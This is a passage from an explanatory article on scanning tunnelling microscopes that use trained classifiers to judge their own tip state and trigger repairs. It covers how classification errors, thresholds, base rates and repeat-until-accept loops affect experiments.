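# Autonomous instruments that act on machine-learned state classifications: how errors spread and how they are contained

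## What does it mean for an instrument to act on a learned classification of its own state?

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) maps a surface atom by atom with a fine metal tip, and its images are reliable only while the tip is in good condition. In an automated STM, a program trained on thousands of earlier images labels each new image "good tip" or "bad tip". If the label is "bad tip", the controller sends a short voltage pulse through the tip to rearrange its last few atoms, then takes another image. This cycle repeats, without a person checking the images, until the program returns "good tip" and the experiment continues.

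The program in this example is a state classifier, a trained model that assigns a measurement to a category describing the instrument's condition. It is part of a closed loop, in which the last measurement determines the next action without an operator. *Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy in-situ Tip Conditioning through Machine Learning* (Rashidi and Wolkow, 2018) describes an early loop of this kind. The microscope scanned silicon coated with hydrogen. Wherever a hydrogen atom is missing, the silicon has a dangling bond, which appears as a bright spot. The classifier sorted images of these spots into "sharp" and "double tip". To repair the tip, the controller pressed it gently into the surface instead of pulsing it. In one demonstration, the program stopped after four repairs, when the classifier returned "sharp". The system was not fully autonomous, because a person chose the area to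 image and the spot where the repairs took place.

### How a tip makes an image, and how it spoils one

The controller holds the tip a few ångströms above a conducting surface (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom) and applies a small voltage. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling. Binnig and Rohrer (1986), in *Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, the Nobel lecture on their invention, gave the resulting current roughly as

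$$I = f(V)\,e^{-\sqrt{\varphi}\,s},$$

where $s$ is the gap in ångströms, $\varphi$ is the height of the energy barrier in electronvolts and $f(V)$ depends on the voltage and the materials. For a typical barrier of about 5 electronvolts, each extra ångström cuts the current to about a tenth. In the usual mode of operation, the tip sweeps over the surface line by line while a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant. The record of those heights is the image.

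This steep fall explains how a piece of etched wire can resolve single atoms. By Binnig and Rohrer's figure, a point on the tip two atoms further back than the foremost one carries about a millionth of the current, so a single atom does nearly all the imaging. The University of Hamburg's *Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* compares the tip to a heap of sand, which almost always has one grain at the very top. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) includes an electron micrograph of a visibly mangled tip that had imaged a crystal with atomic resolution and moved single caesium atoms on it. The team later machined the same tip into a tidier shape, but noted that this guaranteed nothing about the last few atoms. Inspecting a tip under another microscope therefore does not show whether it is fit to measure with.

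A scanning probe microscope produces faulty images when the foremost atoms of its tip are in the wrong arrangement. Krull, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial-intelligence-driven scanning probe microscopy*, collected examples from one kind of molecule on silver. A dull tip blurs the molecules. A tip with two or more points at nearly the same height images each molecule once per point, so copies appear side by side. Contamination on the tip adds features that the surface does not have. An unstable tip changes while it scans, which may cause streaks or a sudden shift partway down the image as the current moves from one point of the tip to another.

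No sensor in the microscope directly measures the arrangement of the tip's apex. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, call it a hidden state because it affects every measurement, but an operator or a program can only infer it from those measurements. Inferring it is difficult because every image combines the effects of the tip and the surface. Streaks may come from an unstable tip or from loose debris, and a row of paired dots may come from a double tip or from real pairs on the surface.

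Tewari, Bastiaans and colleagues (2017), in *Robust procedure for creating and characterizing the atomic structure*, show one way to tell whether a distortion comes from the tip or the sample. They placed a single gold atom on a flat gold surface and found that its image was lopsided. They then placed a second atom, and when its image had the same shape and orientation, they concluded that the tip caused the asymmetry. The test relied on outside knowledge, namely the theoretical prediction that a lone atom scanned by a symmetric tip should look round. A trained classifier also relies on outside knowledge, which comes from the labels people gave the training images. It can recognise a double tip over dangling bonds because somebody first labelled images of dangling bonds taken with good and bad tips.

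### Conditioning

Microscopists cannot see the tip's apex, so they cannot plan its repair atom by atom. Instead, they disturb the tip and check the result. This is called conditioning, and it involves applying a voltage pulse or pressing the tip into the surface. Binnig and Rohrer used versions of both methods. "Sometimes it worked, other times it did not," they said in their Nobel lecture. Similar methods are still in use. For *The absence of a central metal ion destabilizes phthalocyanine on In2O3(111)* (2026), researchers pulsed and dipped the tip on a copper crystal, then finished conditioning it on the sample itself, aiming for a set reading from the force sensor and a sharp image.

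The same action can have different outcomes. In the work of Cheng and colleagues, two pulses were each 5 volts for one millisecond, applied at a corner site 216 nanometres from the area used for comparison. The first left the tip as a cluster with several competing points, and the second sharpened it. The outcomes differed because the pulses acted on different and unknown arrangements of atoms.

A good conditioning procedure can improve the odds of getting a better tip, at least for gold-coated tips on gold, but it can't guarantee that each step will help. Tewari and colleagues repeatedly pressed a platinum-iridium tip into gold, stopping each time at a fixed electrical conductance, and re-imaged their test atom after every 20 presses. The image became less lopsided along a similar, roughly exponential curve in independent runs, until it was within about 4% of a circle. Occasionally the tip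 jumped back to a worse shape. An automated loop therefore has to check the tip after every attempt, so it depends on the classifier both to start the repair and to end it.

### From a score to an action

Most tip classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a doubled spot, and later layers combine the responses into a few output numbers. Rashidi and Wolkow's network took crops of 28 by 28 pixels. It had two layers of filters and two outputs, one for "sharp" and one for "double", which add up to one. Training adjusted the filters until the outputs matched the labels that people had given to about 3,500 images from five years of archives. The network of Krull and colleagues has a single output between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from a good tip.

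An instrument needs a rule to turn a score like this into an action. Krull and colleagues set a threshold of 0.9, so a score of 0.93 counts as "good tip" and a score of 0.85 counts as "bad tip", even though the network rates a good tip as much more likely in both cases. Rashidi and Wolkow instead took a majority vote over all the dangling bonds in the image. Either way, the people who build the loop decide how much evidence of a good tip is needed before the experiment can continue, and that decision can matter as much as the network.

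Any such rule will make two kinds of mistake. A false accept classifies a bad tip as good, so the experiment continues when it should stop. A false reject classifies a good tip as bad, so the controller repairs a tip that was working. The table shows what happens to 100 tips under a hypothetical classifier, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Classified as good | Classified as bad | Total |
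|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 18 | 2 (false rejects) | 20 |
| Truly bad | 6 (false accepts) | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all tips that are truly good, here 20%. Recall is the share of good tips that the classifier accepts, 18 out of 20 or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted tips that are good, 18 out of 24 or 75%. The classifier is right about 92 of the 100 tips even though a quarter of those it accepts are bad, because most of the tips are bad and easy to classify correctly. Gordon, D'Hondt and colleagues (2019), in *Scanning Probe State Recognition With Multi-Class Neural Network Ensembles*, warn of the same problem when most examples are good: with nine good images and one bad, a network reaches 90% accuracy by calling everything good.

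Precision also changes with the proportion of good tips, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose that 80 of the 100 tips are good, and that the classifier still rejects 10% of good tips and accepts 7.5% of bad ones. It now accepts 72 good tips and, on average, 1.5 bad ones, so precision rises to 98%. Its rejections, however, become less reliable. Of the 26.5 tips it rejects, 8 are good, so about 30% of repairs are done on a working tip, compared with fewer than 3% before. A "good tip" result is therefore less trustworthy in the middle of a repair, when most tips are bad, and a "bad tip" result is less trustworthy during a smooth run, a difference that a single accuracy figure from a test set doesn't show.

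The table treats the true state as known, but in practice "truly good" usually means that a person said so. When Gordon and colleagues asked nine microscopists to sort a small set of silicon images, they found only 73% agreement.

### What each error costs

After a false accept, the microscope keeps measuring with a faulty tip and may store the results as sound. If it is also building something, the faulty tip can damage the structure. Rashidi and Wolkow made a wire on their silicon surface by removing hydrogen atoms one at a time with voltage pulses, which requires the tip to sit exactly over each atom. The tip went double after the seventh atom. They note that a double tip causes many misplaced atoms, so a false accept at that point could have put errors in the wire. The user started the repair routine, the tip recovered after three attempts, and the wire reached eight atoms. Similarly,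 *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces* (2024), which describes an automated system for breaking chosen bonds in single molecules, warns that a bad tip may damage the molecules it was meant to alter.

A false reject is sometimes harmless by comparison, because the loop loses only the time needed for a repair and another image. But a pulse that could repair a bad tip could also ruin a good one, so DeepSPM, the system of Krull and colleagues, begins a repair only after ten "bad tip" images in a row. Conditioning can also leave debris on the surface, and the system therefore avoids a zone around every spot where it has conditioned the tip. The bond-breaking system suspends conditioning altogether once it has found a target molecule, because moving away to repair the tip could lose the microscope's position, and the repair might not improve the tip.

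Gordon and colleagues found that raising the threshold increases precision but also produces more false rejects. They considered this acceptable for tasks in which only positive classifications lead to action. That is reasonable for a program that picks usable images out of an archive, where a rejected image stays unused. In a conditioning loop, however, a "bad tip" classification also leads to action. A stricter threshold gives cleaner data but applies more pulses to working tips, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often those pulses do harm.

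Elementary decision theory gives a way to set the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the tip is good, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false accept and $C_{FR}$ the cost of a false reject. Accepting the tip risks an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ and rejecting it risks $p\,C_{FR}$. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{FR}}.$$

By this formula, a threshold of 0.9 suits an experiment in which a false accept does nine times as much harm as a false reject. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold falls to 0.5. The formula holds only if the network's scores match the real frequencies of good tips, which is not guaranteed. Because the threshold depends on the relative harm of the two errors, no single value suits every experiment. After a false accept, a survey that takes thousands of images can discard the bad ones, but a wire built atom by atom may have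 to be restarted.

### The state of the instrument and the state of the sample

Laboratories also use classifiers to identify what is on the surface. This is easily confused with judging the tip, particularly as both kinds of classifier may work from the same image. *AI-equipped scanning probe microscopy* (Diao, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three networks. One sorts each image of a silicon surface into eleven conditions of tip and surface, four of which permit measurement. The other two locate adsorption sites (places where foreign atoms or molecules attach) and the silicon atoms themselves. These two describe the sample, and their results are useful only if the first network classified the measuring conditions correctly. A mistake about one adsorption site spoils one entry in the data, whereas a mistake about the tip can affect everything the microscope records until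 the next correct check.

*Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar separation in a microscope that measures how a material deforms under voltage. The software maps scientifically interesting features, such as the boundaries between regions of different electrical polarisation, and separately maps where scratches, particles or unstable contact would make a measurement unreliable. In their demonstration, 76.2% of the image remained open for measurement after the software excluded the unreliable areas and left a margin at the border.

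The separation also matters for choosing a remedy. The instrument should move elsewhere if the patch of sample is rough or dirty, but condition the tip if the tip is bad. DeepSPM therefore checks the range of heights in the image and passes the image to the tip classifier only if the surface is not too rough. Without such a check, sample flaws and tip flaws are easy to confuse. In one of Rashidi and Wolkow's images, a defect in the silicon lay close to a dangling bond, and the network labelled that bond "double tip" although the tip was sharp. The labels on the other bonds outvoted this one, but if that bond had been the only one in view, the controller would have gone on to repair a good tip.

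Outside microscopy, the boundary between the instrument and the object it classifies falls in different places. To tune a quantum dot, a tiny region of semiconductor that can trap single electrons, a controller classifies the dot's charge state from electrical measurements and uses the result to choose the next voltages. The dot is therefore both the object being classified and the device being tuned. In a robotic materials laboratory, a model classifies the product instead, identifying the crystals in a freshly made powder from its X-ray pattern, and the software uses the result to choose the next synthesis.

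## How accurate are tip-state classifiers?

The better tip classifiers match expert labels on about 90% to 97% of images that are clear enough for experts to label. Experts repeat their own earlier labels about as often. There is much less evidence from running microscopes, where nobody removes the confusing images first.

### The first networks

The 97% figure comes from Rashidi and Wolkow, whose convolutional network sorts images of dangling bonds on silicon into "sharp" and "double". They trained five kinds of model on the same roughly 3,500 images. The convolutional network scored 0.97, three older statistical methods scored between 0.84 and 0.89, and a plain fully connected network scored 0.78.

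It is unclear what the 0.97 measures. Rashidi and Wolkow call it precision in their table and accuracy in their text, and in their abstract they describe it as the share of degraded tips that the network identified. These measures can differ widely. Suppose a network classifies 100 double tips and 100 sharp ones, and labels 97 of the double tips and 20 of the sharp tips as double. It has identified 97% of the degraded tips, but its accuracy is 88.5% and its precision, the share of its "double" labels that are correct, is only 83%. All three would be 97% if the network mislabelled three tips of each kind, so all three descriptions may well be right, but the published figures don't settle it. When Barker, Blowey and colleagues (2024) compared published classifiers in *Automated Scanning Probe Tip State Classification without Machine Learning*, they treated the 0.97 as accuracy and marked the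 precision as not given.

Rashidi and Wolkow also do not state how many images they tested on, or how they separated these from the training images. This matters because one scan can contain many dangling bonds, all imaged with the same tip. If crops from one scan went into both sets, the test was easier than classifying images from a new tip on a new day. They report that a majority vote over several bonds raised the accuracy beyond 99%. This gain requires the errors at different bonds to be largely independent.

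Gordon, D'Hondt and colleagues (2019), in *Scanning tunneling state recognition with multi-class neural network ensembles*, set a harder task. They collected 13,789 images of silicon, gold and copper, and the network had to classify each as one of several kinds of good or bad image. The silicon images were taken at many rotations and were 3 to 80 nanometres across. They tried several network designs and combined the votes of three networks for each surface. For comparison, they trained Rashidi and Wolkow's design on the same images.

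| | Silicon (4 classes) | Gold (6 classes) | Copper (6 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, vote of three networks | 78% | 86% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy, Rashidi and Wolkow's design | 62% | 55% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy, random guessing | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Mean precision, vote of three networks | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Mean precision, Rashidi and Wolkow's design | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

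Balanced accuracy averages the share of images that the network gets right in each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With images shrunk to roughly the size that Rashidi and Wolkow had used, their design did about as well as guessing. This does not refute the original 97%, which came from tight crops around one isolated defect, at one scale and with two possible answers. But a score applies to a particular combination of network, surface and task, and is weak evidence of how the same network will perform elsewhere.

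Many of the mistakes confused one good state with another, or one bad state with another. When Gordon and colleagues merged the classes into "good" and "bad", balanced accuracy rose to 93% on silicon and 91% on gold, with mean precisions of 0.96 and 0.97. A conditioning loop that needs only a good-or-bad classification should be judged by these figures. Performance on copper did not improve, because the networks there were poor at recognising both tip changes and sharp atomic resolution, the one desirable state.

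Tip changes were hard to detect on silicon too. A tip that changes partway through a scan leaves a horizontal break in the image, and the team trained a separate network to detect these breaks. They measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen image with a tip change higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. The tip-change network reached about 0.8, while the main network reached 0.98 for general defects. With a strict threshold, the tip-change network raised few false alarms but missed more real changes.

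Microscopists rarely wait for the whole image before judging a tip. Gordon, Junqueira and Moriarty (2019), in *Embedding Human Heuristics in Machine-Learning-Enabled Probe Microscopy*, note that 1% or 2% of a scan can be enough to recognise a particularly poor tip, whereas earlier networks needed a complete frame. They took 6,167 archived silicon images and hid the later lines to imitate a scan in progress. Filling the missing lines with a constant value let the network judge a scan from its first lines, but lowered its balanced accuracy on complete images by up to 22%. When it judged each line separately, the network could not distinguish one kind of good tip from another, because a single line across separate atoms looks the same as a line across rows.

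Their best design used a 20-line window that moved down the scan one line at a time, and passed the results to a second network that kept a memory of earlier windows. By the end of a 128-line scan, its balanced accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 85.6% for a network trained on complete images. They estimated that combining these methods would make automatic assessment about 100 times faster, or roughly as fast as a person.

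A moving window should also reveal a tip change at the line where it happens. Gordon and colleagues showed examples but could not give an error rate, because nobody had marked where each change occurs in the archived images. All their scores come from images with a single tip state.

### A network, a template and human operators

Barker and colleagues made the most informative comparison so far, testing a neural network, a much simpler method and human operators on two silicon surfaces. One was the 7×7 surface of clean silicon, named after the size of its repeating pattern. The other was boron-doped silicon, on which dangling bonds stand out as bright spots.

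The simpler method is template matching. It needs one small picture of a surface feature taken with a good tip, such as a hole in the 7×7 pattern and the six atoms around it. A program slides this template over a new image and calculates at every position how closely the two agree:

$$\gamma(i,j)=\frac{\sum_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f_{i,j}]\,[t(x-i,y-j)-\bar t\,]}{\sqrt{\sum_{x,y}[f(x,y)-\bar f_{i,j}]^2\;\sum_{x,y}[t(x-i,y-j)-\bar t\,]^2}}$$

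$f$ is the image, $t$ is the template, and the bars mark averages over the patch the template covers. Subtracting the averages and dividing by the spread removes differences in overall height and contrast, so the score depends only on the feature's shape. An exact match gives 1. The program takes the best match in the image, or the average of the best few, and classifies the tip as good if this value is above 0.92. Doubled or blurred atoms match the template poorly.

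The table gives the published accuracy and precision. The error counts are estimates based on those percentages and the share of good images, which was about 30% in every test.

| | Images | Accuracy | Precision | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 silicon, template | 174 | 90% | 97% | about 1 | about 16 |
| 7×7 silicon, network | 174 | 96% | 92% | about 4 | about 3 |
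| 7×7 silicon, operator | 130 | 92% | 93% | about 2 | about 8 |
| Boron-doped silicon, template | 259 | 89% | 95% | about 3 | about 26 |
| Boron-doped silicon, network | 259 | 90% | 97% | about 2 | about 24 |
| Boron-doped silicon, operator | 170 | 95% | 88% | about 7 | about 2 |

Let $G$ be the number of good images, $E$ the number of errors and $P$ the precision. The classifier then accepts $(G-E)/(2-1/P)$ good images. Subtracting this from $G$ gives the number of good images it rejects, and subtracting that result from $E$ gives the number of bad images it accepts.

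On 7×7 silicon, the template's lead in precision, 97% against 92%, depends on about three images. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 82% to 97% for the network and 86% to 99% for the template, so the test can't show which method is more precise. The difference in false rejects is clearer. The template rejected almost a third of the good tips on that surface, and both automatic methods did so on boron-doped silicon. Barker and colleagues accept this because they think a false reject only delays the loop in reaching a good tip, but their view leaves out the risk that conditioning ruins a working tip.

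Two methods can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and precision. Barker and colleagues applied template matching to a public set of images of carbon monoxide molecules, on which another group's neural network had reached 95% accuracy and 90% precision. Template matching reached 62% accuracy and 99% precision. It rejected many good tips, but almost all the tips it accepted were good. Which method is better depends on whether it is worse to reject a good tip or to accept a bad one.

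The human scores of 92% and 95% also need careful interpretation. Four microscopists labelled the 7×7 images, and the team tested their consistency by showing each of them a random tenth of the images again. The 92% is the score of the most consistent of the four. A single microscopist labelled the boron-doped images, after the team had found on the 7×7 surface that one labeller was as accurate as several. The 95% comes entirely from repeated images, so it measures how often that person gave the same answer twice, whether or not the answer was correct.

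### What the test sets leave out

Before any training or testing, Barker and colleagues removed the images that were hard to label. For 7×7 silicon, they kept an image only if at least three of the four microscopists agreed on its label. For the boron-doped surface, which had a single labeller, they removed the images that the labeller marked as uncertain. They also removed images in which the tip had clearly changed during the scan. These steps cut the 7×7 set from 1,308 images to 873 and the boron-doped set from 1,701 to 1,296.

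The test sizes suggest that the operators had a harder test than the classifiers. The classifiers' test sets of 174 and 259 images are each a fifth of the set left after ambiguous images were removed, while the operators' samples of 130 and 170 are each a tenth of the original set. If the repeated images did come from the original sets, only the operators were tested on some of the ambiguous images, which biases the comparison in the classifiers' favor.

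The studies of partial scans used a stricter filter. Gordon and colleagues set aside 1,180 silicon images as a blind test, then removed every image that fitted more than one category or that the labellers disagreed on. This left 648 images, so 45% of the original set was not scored.

Cleaning a training set helps because contradictory labels make a network worse, and an image that experts cannot classify gives it nothing definite to learn. But a running instrument must act after every scan, including those that experts would disagree about. Its tip also changes regularly. In preliminary tests for *AI-equipped scanning probe microscopy*, the tip's apex changed in about 6.3% of the voltage sweeps used to measure single atoms.

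A rough calculation shows how much the unclear images that the team removed could affect accuracy. Suppose a microscope met clear and unclear images in the proportions of the original 7×7 set, two thirds to one third, and the network classified about 96% of the clear ones and half of the unclear ones correctly. Its overall accuracy would be about 81%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because nobody scored the network on the removed images and a live experiment may produce a different mixture.

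Precision might suffer less than accuracy. In the study of three surfaces, Gordon and colleagues noticed that ambiguous images often received confidence scores below 0.5. A classifier with a strict threshold would label most such images "bad", causing extra repairs but few false accepts. This is reasonable to hope for with blurred or mixed images, but less so when the tip changes near the end of a scan, because most of the image was recorded while the tip was still good.

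The remaining labels are still opinions, because in all four studies people judged the tips by looking at the images, and nobody compared the labels with an independent picture of the tip's apex. Rashidi and Wolkow had sharpened their tips to a single atom under a field ion microscope, which can show the apex directly, but they did this before the scanning that reshaped the tips. The scores therefore measure agreement with experts, which limits them in two ways.

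If the classifier and the expert make unrelated mistakes, agreement understates the classifier's accuracy. Let the classifier be right with probability $a$ and the expert with probability $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

When a test uses labels from an expert who is right 95% of the time, a perfect classifier scores 95%, and one that is also right 95% of the time scores only 90.5%, assuming two classes and errors independent of the expert's. Above that score, the test can't distinguish a better classifier from a worse one that shares more of the expert's errors.

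A test can overstate a classifier's accuracy when the training and test labels contain the same mistakes, which is likely if the same people labelled both sets of images. If a labeller always mistakes a certain kind of slightly double tip for a sharp one, the network will learn to do the same, and the test will count its mistake as correct. A high score then partly measures how well the network has copied one laboratory's judgement.

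How much experts disagree depends on the question they have to answer. Gordon and colleagues asked labellers to choose among several tip states with no sharp boundaries between them. The labellers agreed on 78% of the silicon images, and Gordon and colleagues tentatively suggested that a network with human ability would score about the same. For the simpler choice between good and bad, Barker and colleagues found that no labeller disagreed with the majority on more than 10% of the images. Even so, they discarded a third of their 7×7 images when they removed ambiguous scans and tip changes.

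### Forty good tips among two thousand

Barker and colleagues faced a different problem on copper, where few tips counted as good. They judged the tip by how it imaged single copper atoms on a flat copper surface. Such an atom sticks up well above the surface, so a second point further up the tip can also image it, making it look misshapen or doubled. The labeller called 40 of the 2,036 images good and the rest bad.

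The method Barker and colleagues used classified these images with 99% accuracy. Because about 98% of the images show bad tips, a program that called every tip bad would be nearly as accurate, but it would never let an experiment begin. The method's precision was 81%, so about one in five of the tips it accepted was bad.

The method first finds a copper atom with a template and then measures how round it looks. The template alone was not sensitive enough, because a slightly oval atom still matched a round one closely. The program therefore traces the atom's outline at four different heights, measures the distance $r$ from the centre to the outline in many directions, and calculates

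$$C = \frac{\sigma(r)}{\bar r},$$

the standard deviation of that distance divided by its mean. A perfect circle gives 0. The tip counts as good if the average over the four outlines is below 0.035.

The published figures do not include recall, the share of good tips that the method accepted, and good tips were so rare that accuracy and precision give only a wide range for it. An accuracy that rounds to 99% allows between 11 and 30 errors in 2,036 images. Combined with a precision of 81%, this means that the method accepted between 13 and 38 of the 40 good tips.

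The 81% precision on copper is low mainly because bad tips outnumbered good ones by about 50 to 1. At most nine of the 1,996 bad tips were classified as good, fewer than one in 200. With the same error rates on a set containing 30% good tips, like the silicon sets, the precision would have been about 99%. If good tips were as rare on silicon as on copper, and error rates stayed the same, the precision of the network from the 7×7 test would fall from 92% to about 35%, and that of the template method from 97% to about 60%. At the same share of good tips, the copper method is therefore more precise than either silicon method, although its reported precision is lower.

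Barker and colleagues could not train a neural network on the copper images. Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error over the examples, and with 50 bad images for every good one, a network can remove nearly all of that error by classifying every image as bad. Training still failed after they tried two standard remedies, adding flipped and rotated copies of the images and giving the rare class more weight. These remedies probably failed because they add no new information. A rotated image shows the same tip again, and a heavier weight only increases the influence of the same few examples. Collecting more images of good tips would have helped, but the script that had gathered about 30% good images on silicon produced only 2% on copper.

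Template matching avoids this difficulty because it needs one good image and no training, but it fails on surfaces without a distinctive repeating feature. The bare gold that Gordon and colleagues classified with a network shows only a faint herringbone pattern. Barker and colleagues considered this pattern unsuitable for a template.

Another copper dataset, with football-shaped carbon molecules on the surface, was similarly unbalanced, and the team did not label all of it. They ran the template method first and labelled only the images it accepted, which gave a precision of 87% for the tip's foremost point. Labelling only accepted images would also work on a live instrument, since a person can check a few dozen of them much faster than thousands of images. However, this measures only false accepts and cannot show how many good tips the program rejected.

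### Live instruments and newer systems

Barker and colleagues used their template method to control a microscope. In 20 runs on 7×7 silicon, the program needed an average of 12 conditioning attempts, or about ten minutes, to take the tip from "bad" to "good", so the loop finishes in a practical time. But the program stops when its own classifier labels the tip "good", and Barker and colleagues do not report in the main text how many of the 20 final tips a microscopist would also have accepted.

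Later systems run for longer and do more, but their published accuracy still comes from selected images. The room-temperature system in *AI-equipped scanning probe microscopy* took 45 consecutive images while choosing its own scan areas, and recorded 324 electrical measurements on individual silicon atoms. The team reports two accuracy figures for the network that judges tip and surface, 87% to 90% in one place and 93% in another. They selected 2,082 images from more than 10,000 for varied appearance and a balance between categories, then kept a fifth for validation. A trained model could propose labels for people to check. This saves a great deal of work, but people may accept a suggested label in borderline cases where they would otherwise have chosen a different one.

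For one image from that system, the network gave 0.53 to a good state and 0.47 to "bad area". The team read this as a good tip over a surface with defects, so both answers were partly right. A small change in the scores would have reversed the leading answer. Gordon and colleagues would have removed an image that fitted two categories from their test, but this one came up while the microscope was in use.

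*Autonomous Laboratory Agent via Customized Domain-Specific Language Model and Modular AI Interface* (Diao, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the same laboratory that places a language model above the tip classifier to turn written requests into instrument commands. When asked for an atomically resolved image of a very small area, the system plans to condition the tip, correct for thermal drift, set the scan size and start the scan. Its commands matched the expected ones in 99.3% of tests with explicit instructions and 95.2% of tests that required planning.

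Those percentages cover only the language model's commands. When the model issues a conditioning command, a separate convolutional network classifies the images to determine when the tip is good enough. Neither the main text nor the methods section gives an error rate for that network. The language model receives no feedback from the experimental results, so it cannot detect the network's errors, and a system of this kind can issue every command correctly and still measure with a bad tip.

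Other recent work has not closed the gap. *Hybrid Machine Learning to Classify STM Tip States* (Sheldrake, 2026) describes a network trained, like Rashidi and Wolkow's, on years of archived data, but using electrical spectra as well as images. Alonso Perez and colleagues (2026) still cite classifiers from 2018 to 2022 as their examples of automated tip preparation. In *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (2025), Kolev, Rodani and colleagues wrote that conditioning lacks robust automated solutions across different materials and experimental conditions. They suggest using Barker and colleagues' template method to label training data for larger networks with less effort. That would ease the shortage of labelled images, but the networks could also learn to reject good tips, as the template does.

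Cheng and colleagues came closer to a live test with their language-model agents, which condition a tip and decide when to deliver it. After the runs, a human expert judged from the images whether each tip was fit to deliver, and the team compared these judgements with a numerical score of image quality. One of the images classed as undelivered came from a human operator's best effort to restore a deliberately bent tip. This check can reveal a false accept at the end of a run, but to count the working tips that an agent needlessly repaired along the way, the expert would have to label every image taken in between.

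## How does one wrong classification affect the next steps of an experiment?

In a closed loop, a wrong label affects what the instrument does next, and therefore which images the classifier receives afterwards, whereas on a test set it affects only one image. How far an error spreads depends partly on the classifier's error rates and partly on the rules for starting and stopping a repair.

### Repeating until the classifier accepts

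The simplest loop, like that of Rashidi and Wolkow, repeats conditioning until the classifier returns "good". Let each attempt produce a good tip with probability $p$. The classifier accepts a good tip with probability $s$, its recall, and a bad tip with probability $f$, its false accept rate. An attempt then ends the loop on a good tip with probability $ps$ and on a bad tip with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise the loop starts again with the same odds, so rejections delay the ending without changing the ratio between good and bad endings. The chance of finishing on a bad tip is

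$$P(\text{bad ending})=\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+ps}.$$

This number is one minus the classifier's precision when the base rate is $p$. The relevant base rate is therefore how often conditioning works, which may differ greatly from the share of good tips in an archive of images.

| Chance that one attempt works ($p$) | Recall ($s$) | False accept rate ($f$) | Average attempts | Bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
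| 30% | 95% | 5% | 3 | 11% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 7 | 32% |
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 15 | 72% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 50 | 5% |

The first three rows describe the same classifier, which correctly classifies about 95% of good tips and 95% of bad ones. If conditioning produces a good tip three times in ten, about one run in nine ends on a bad tip. If it produces one only once in fifty, the proportion of good tips among the copper images, nearly three quarters of runs end on a bad tip. For 95% of runs to end on a good tip at this lower success rate, the false accept rate has to fall to about 0.1%. The loop then needs 50 attempts on average instead of 15, because it has to wait for a tip that is actually good. Speed alone therefore can't distinguish a loop with an effective repair procedure from one with a lenient classifier.

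In Barker and colleagues' 20 live runs on silicon, the program took 12 attempts on average, so it accepted about one tip in 12. Their test suggests that it accepted about 69% of good tips and 0.8% of bad ones. At those rates, about 11% of attempts produced a good tip, and about 9% of the runs, or two of the 20, ended with a bad one. But the 0.8% is based on a single false accept. If there had been three, the estimated share of runs ending with a bad tip would rise to 27%, or five of the 20.

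Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the same result for language models that produce many answers and submit one that an imperfect checker has accepted. The derivation also covers a loop that gives up after $N$ attempts. If $A = ps+(1-p)f$ is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt, the chance of finishing with a correct result is

$$\frac{ps}{A}\left[1-(1-A)^N\right].$$

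The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that the checker ever accepts a tip. More attempts raise only the second factor. In the third row of the table, the chance of finishing with a good tip is 14% after ten attempts and 27% after fifty, and it never exceeds 28%.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model judges the measurements. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) had models decide whether measurements of single defects in diamond, which serve as tiny magnetic sensors, contained a resonance. GPT-5.5 missed no real resonance, but when it had only the data and the pulse sequence, it reported a resonance in 15% of the empty measurements at its lowest reasoning setting and in 53% at its highest. If one candidate defect in four has the resonance and an agent searching for a usable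 defect stops at the first one it accepts, it would stop at a wrong candidate in 31% of searches at the lowest setting and 61% at the highest. When the model first had to calculate what signal to expect, false positives fell to 3.7% or less, which would reduce the share of searches that stop at a wrong candidate to 10% at most.

All these figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that classification errors are independent of each other. But Krull and colleagues observed that the state of a real tip depends on the particular sequence of earlier conditioning actions. Some tips may also be much harder to repair than others. Iyengar gives a comparable case from mathematics problems, in which a language model succeeded on 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would be expected to solve 96% of them at least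 once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128 problems.

When some repairs are harder than others, a late acceptance is less trustworthy. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that false positives became more common as a model made more attempts at programming tasks, because it solved the easy tasks early and false positives were more likely on the tasks that remained. For a microscope, suppose half of all repairs have a 30% chance of success per attempt and the other half 2%, with the same 95% classifier. If the classifier accepts the tip after the first attempt, there is a 22% chance that the tip is bad. If it accepts after ten rejections, the chance is 62%, because nearly all the remaining repairs are hard ones. But when each attempt improves the tip a little, as Tewari and colleagues' repeated presses into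 gold usually did, a later acceptance is more trustworthy than an early one.

### DeepSPM's 86 hours

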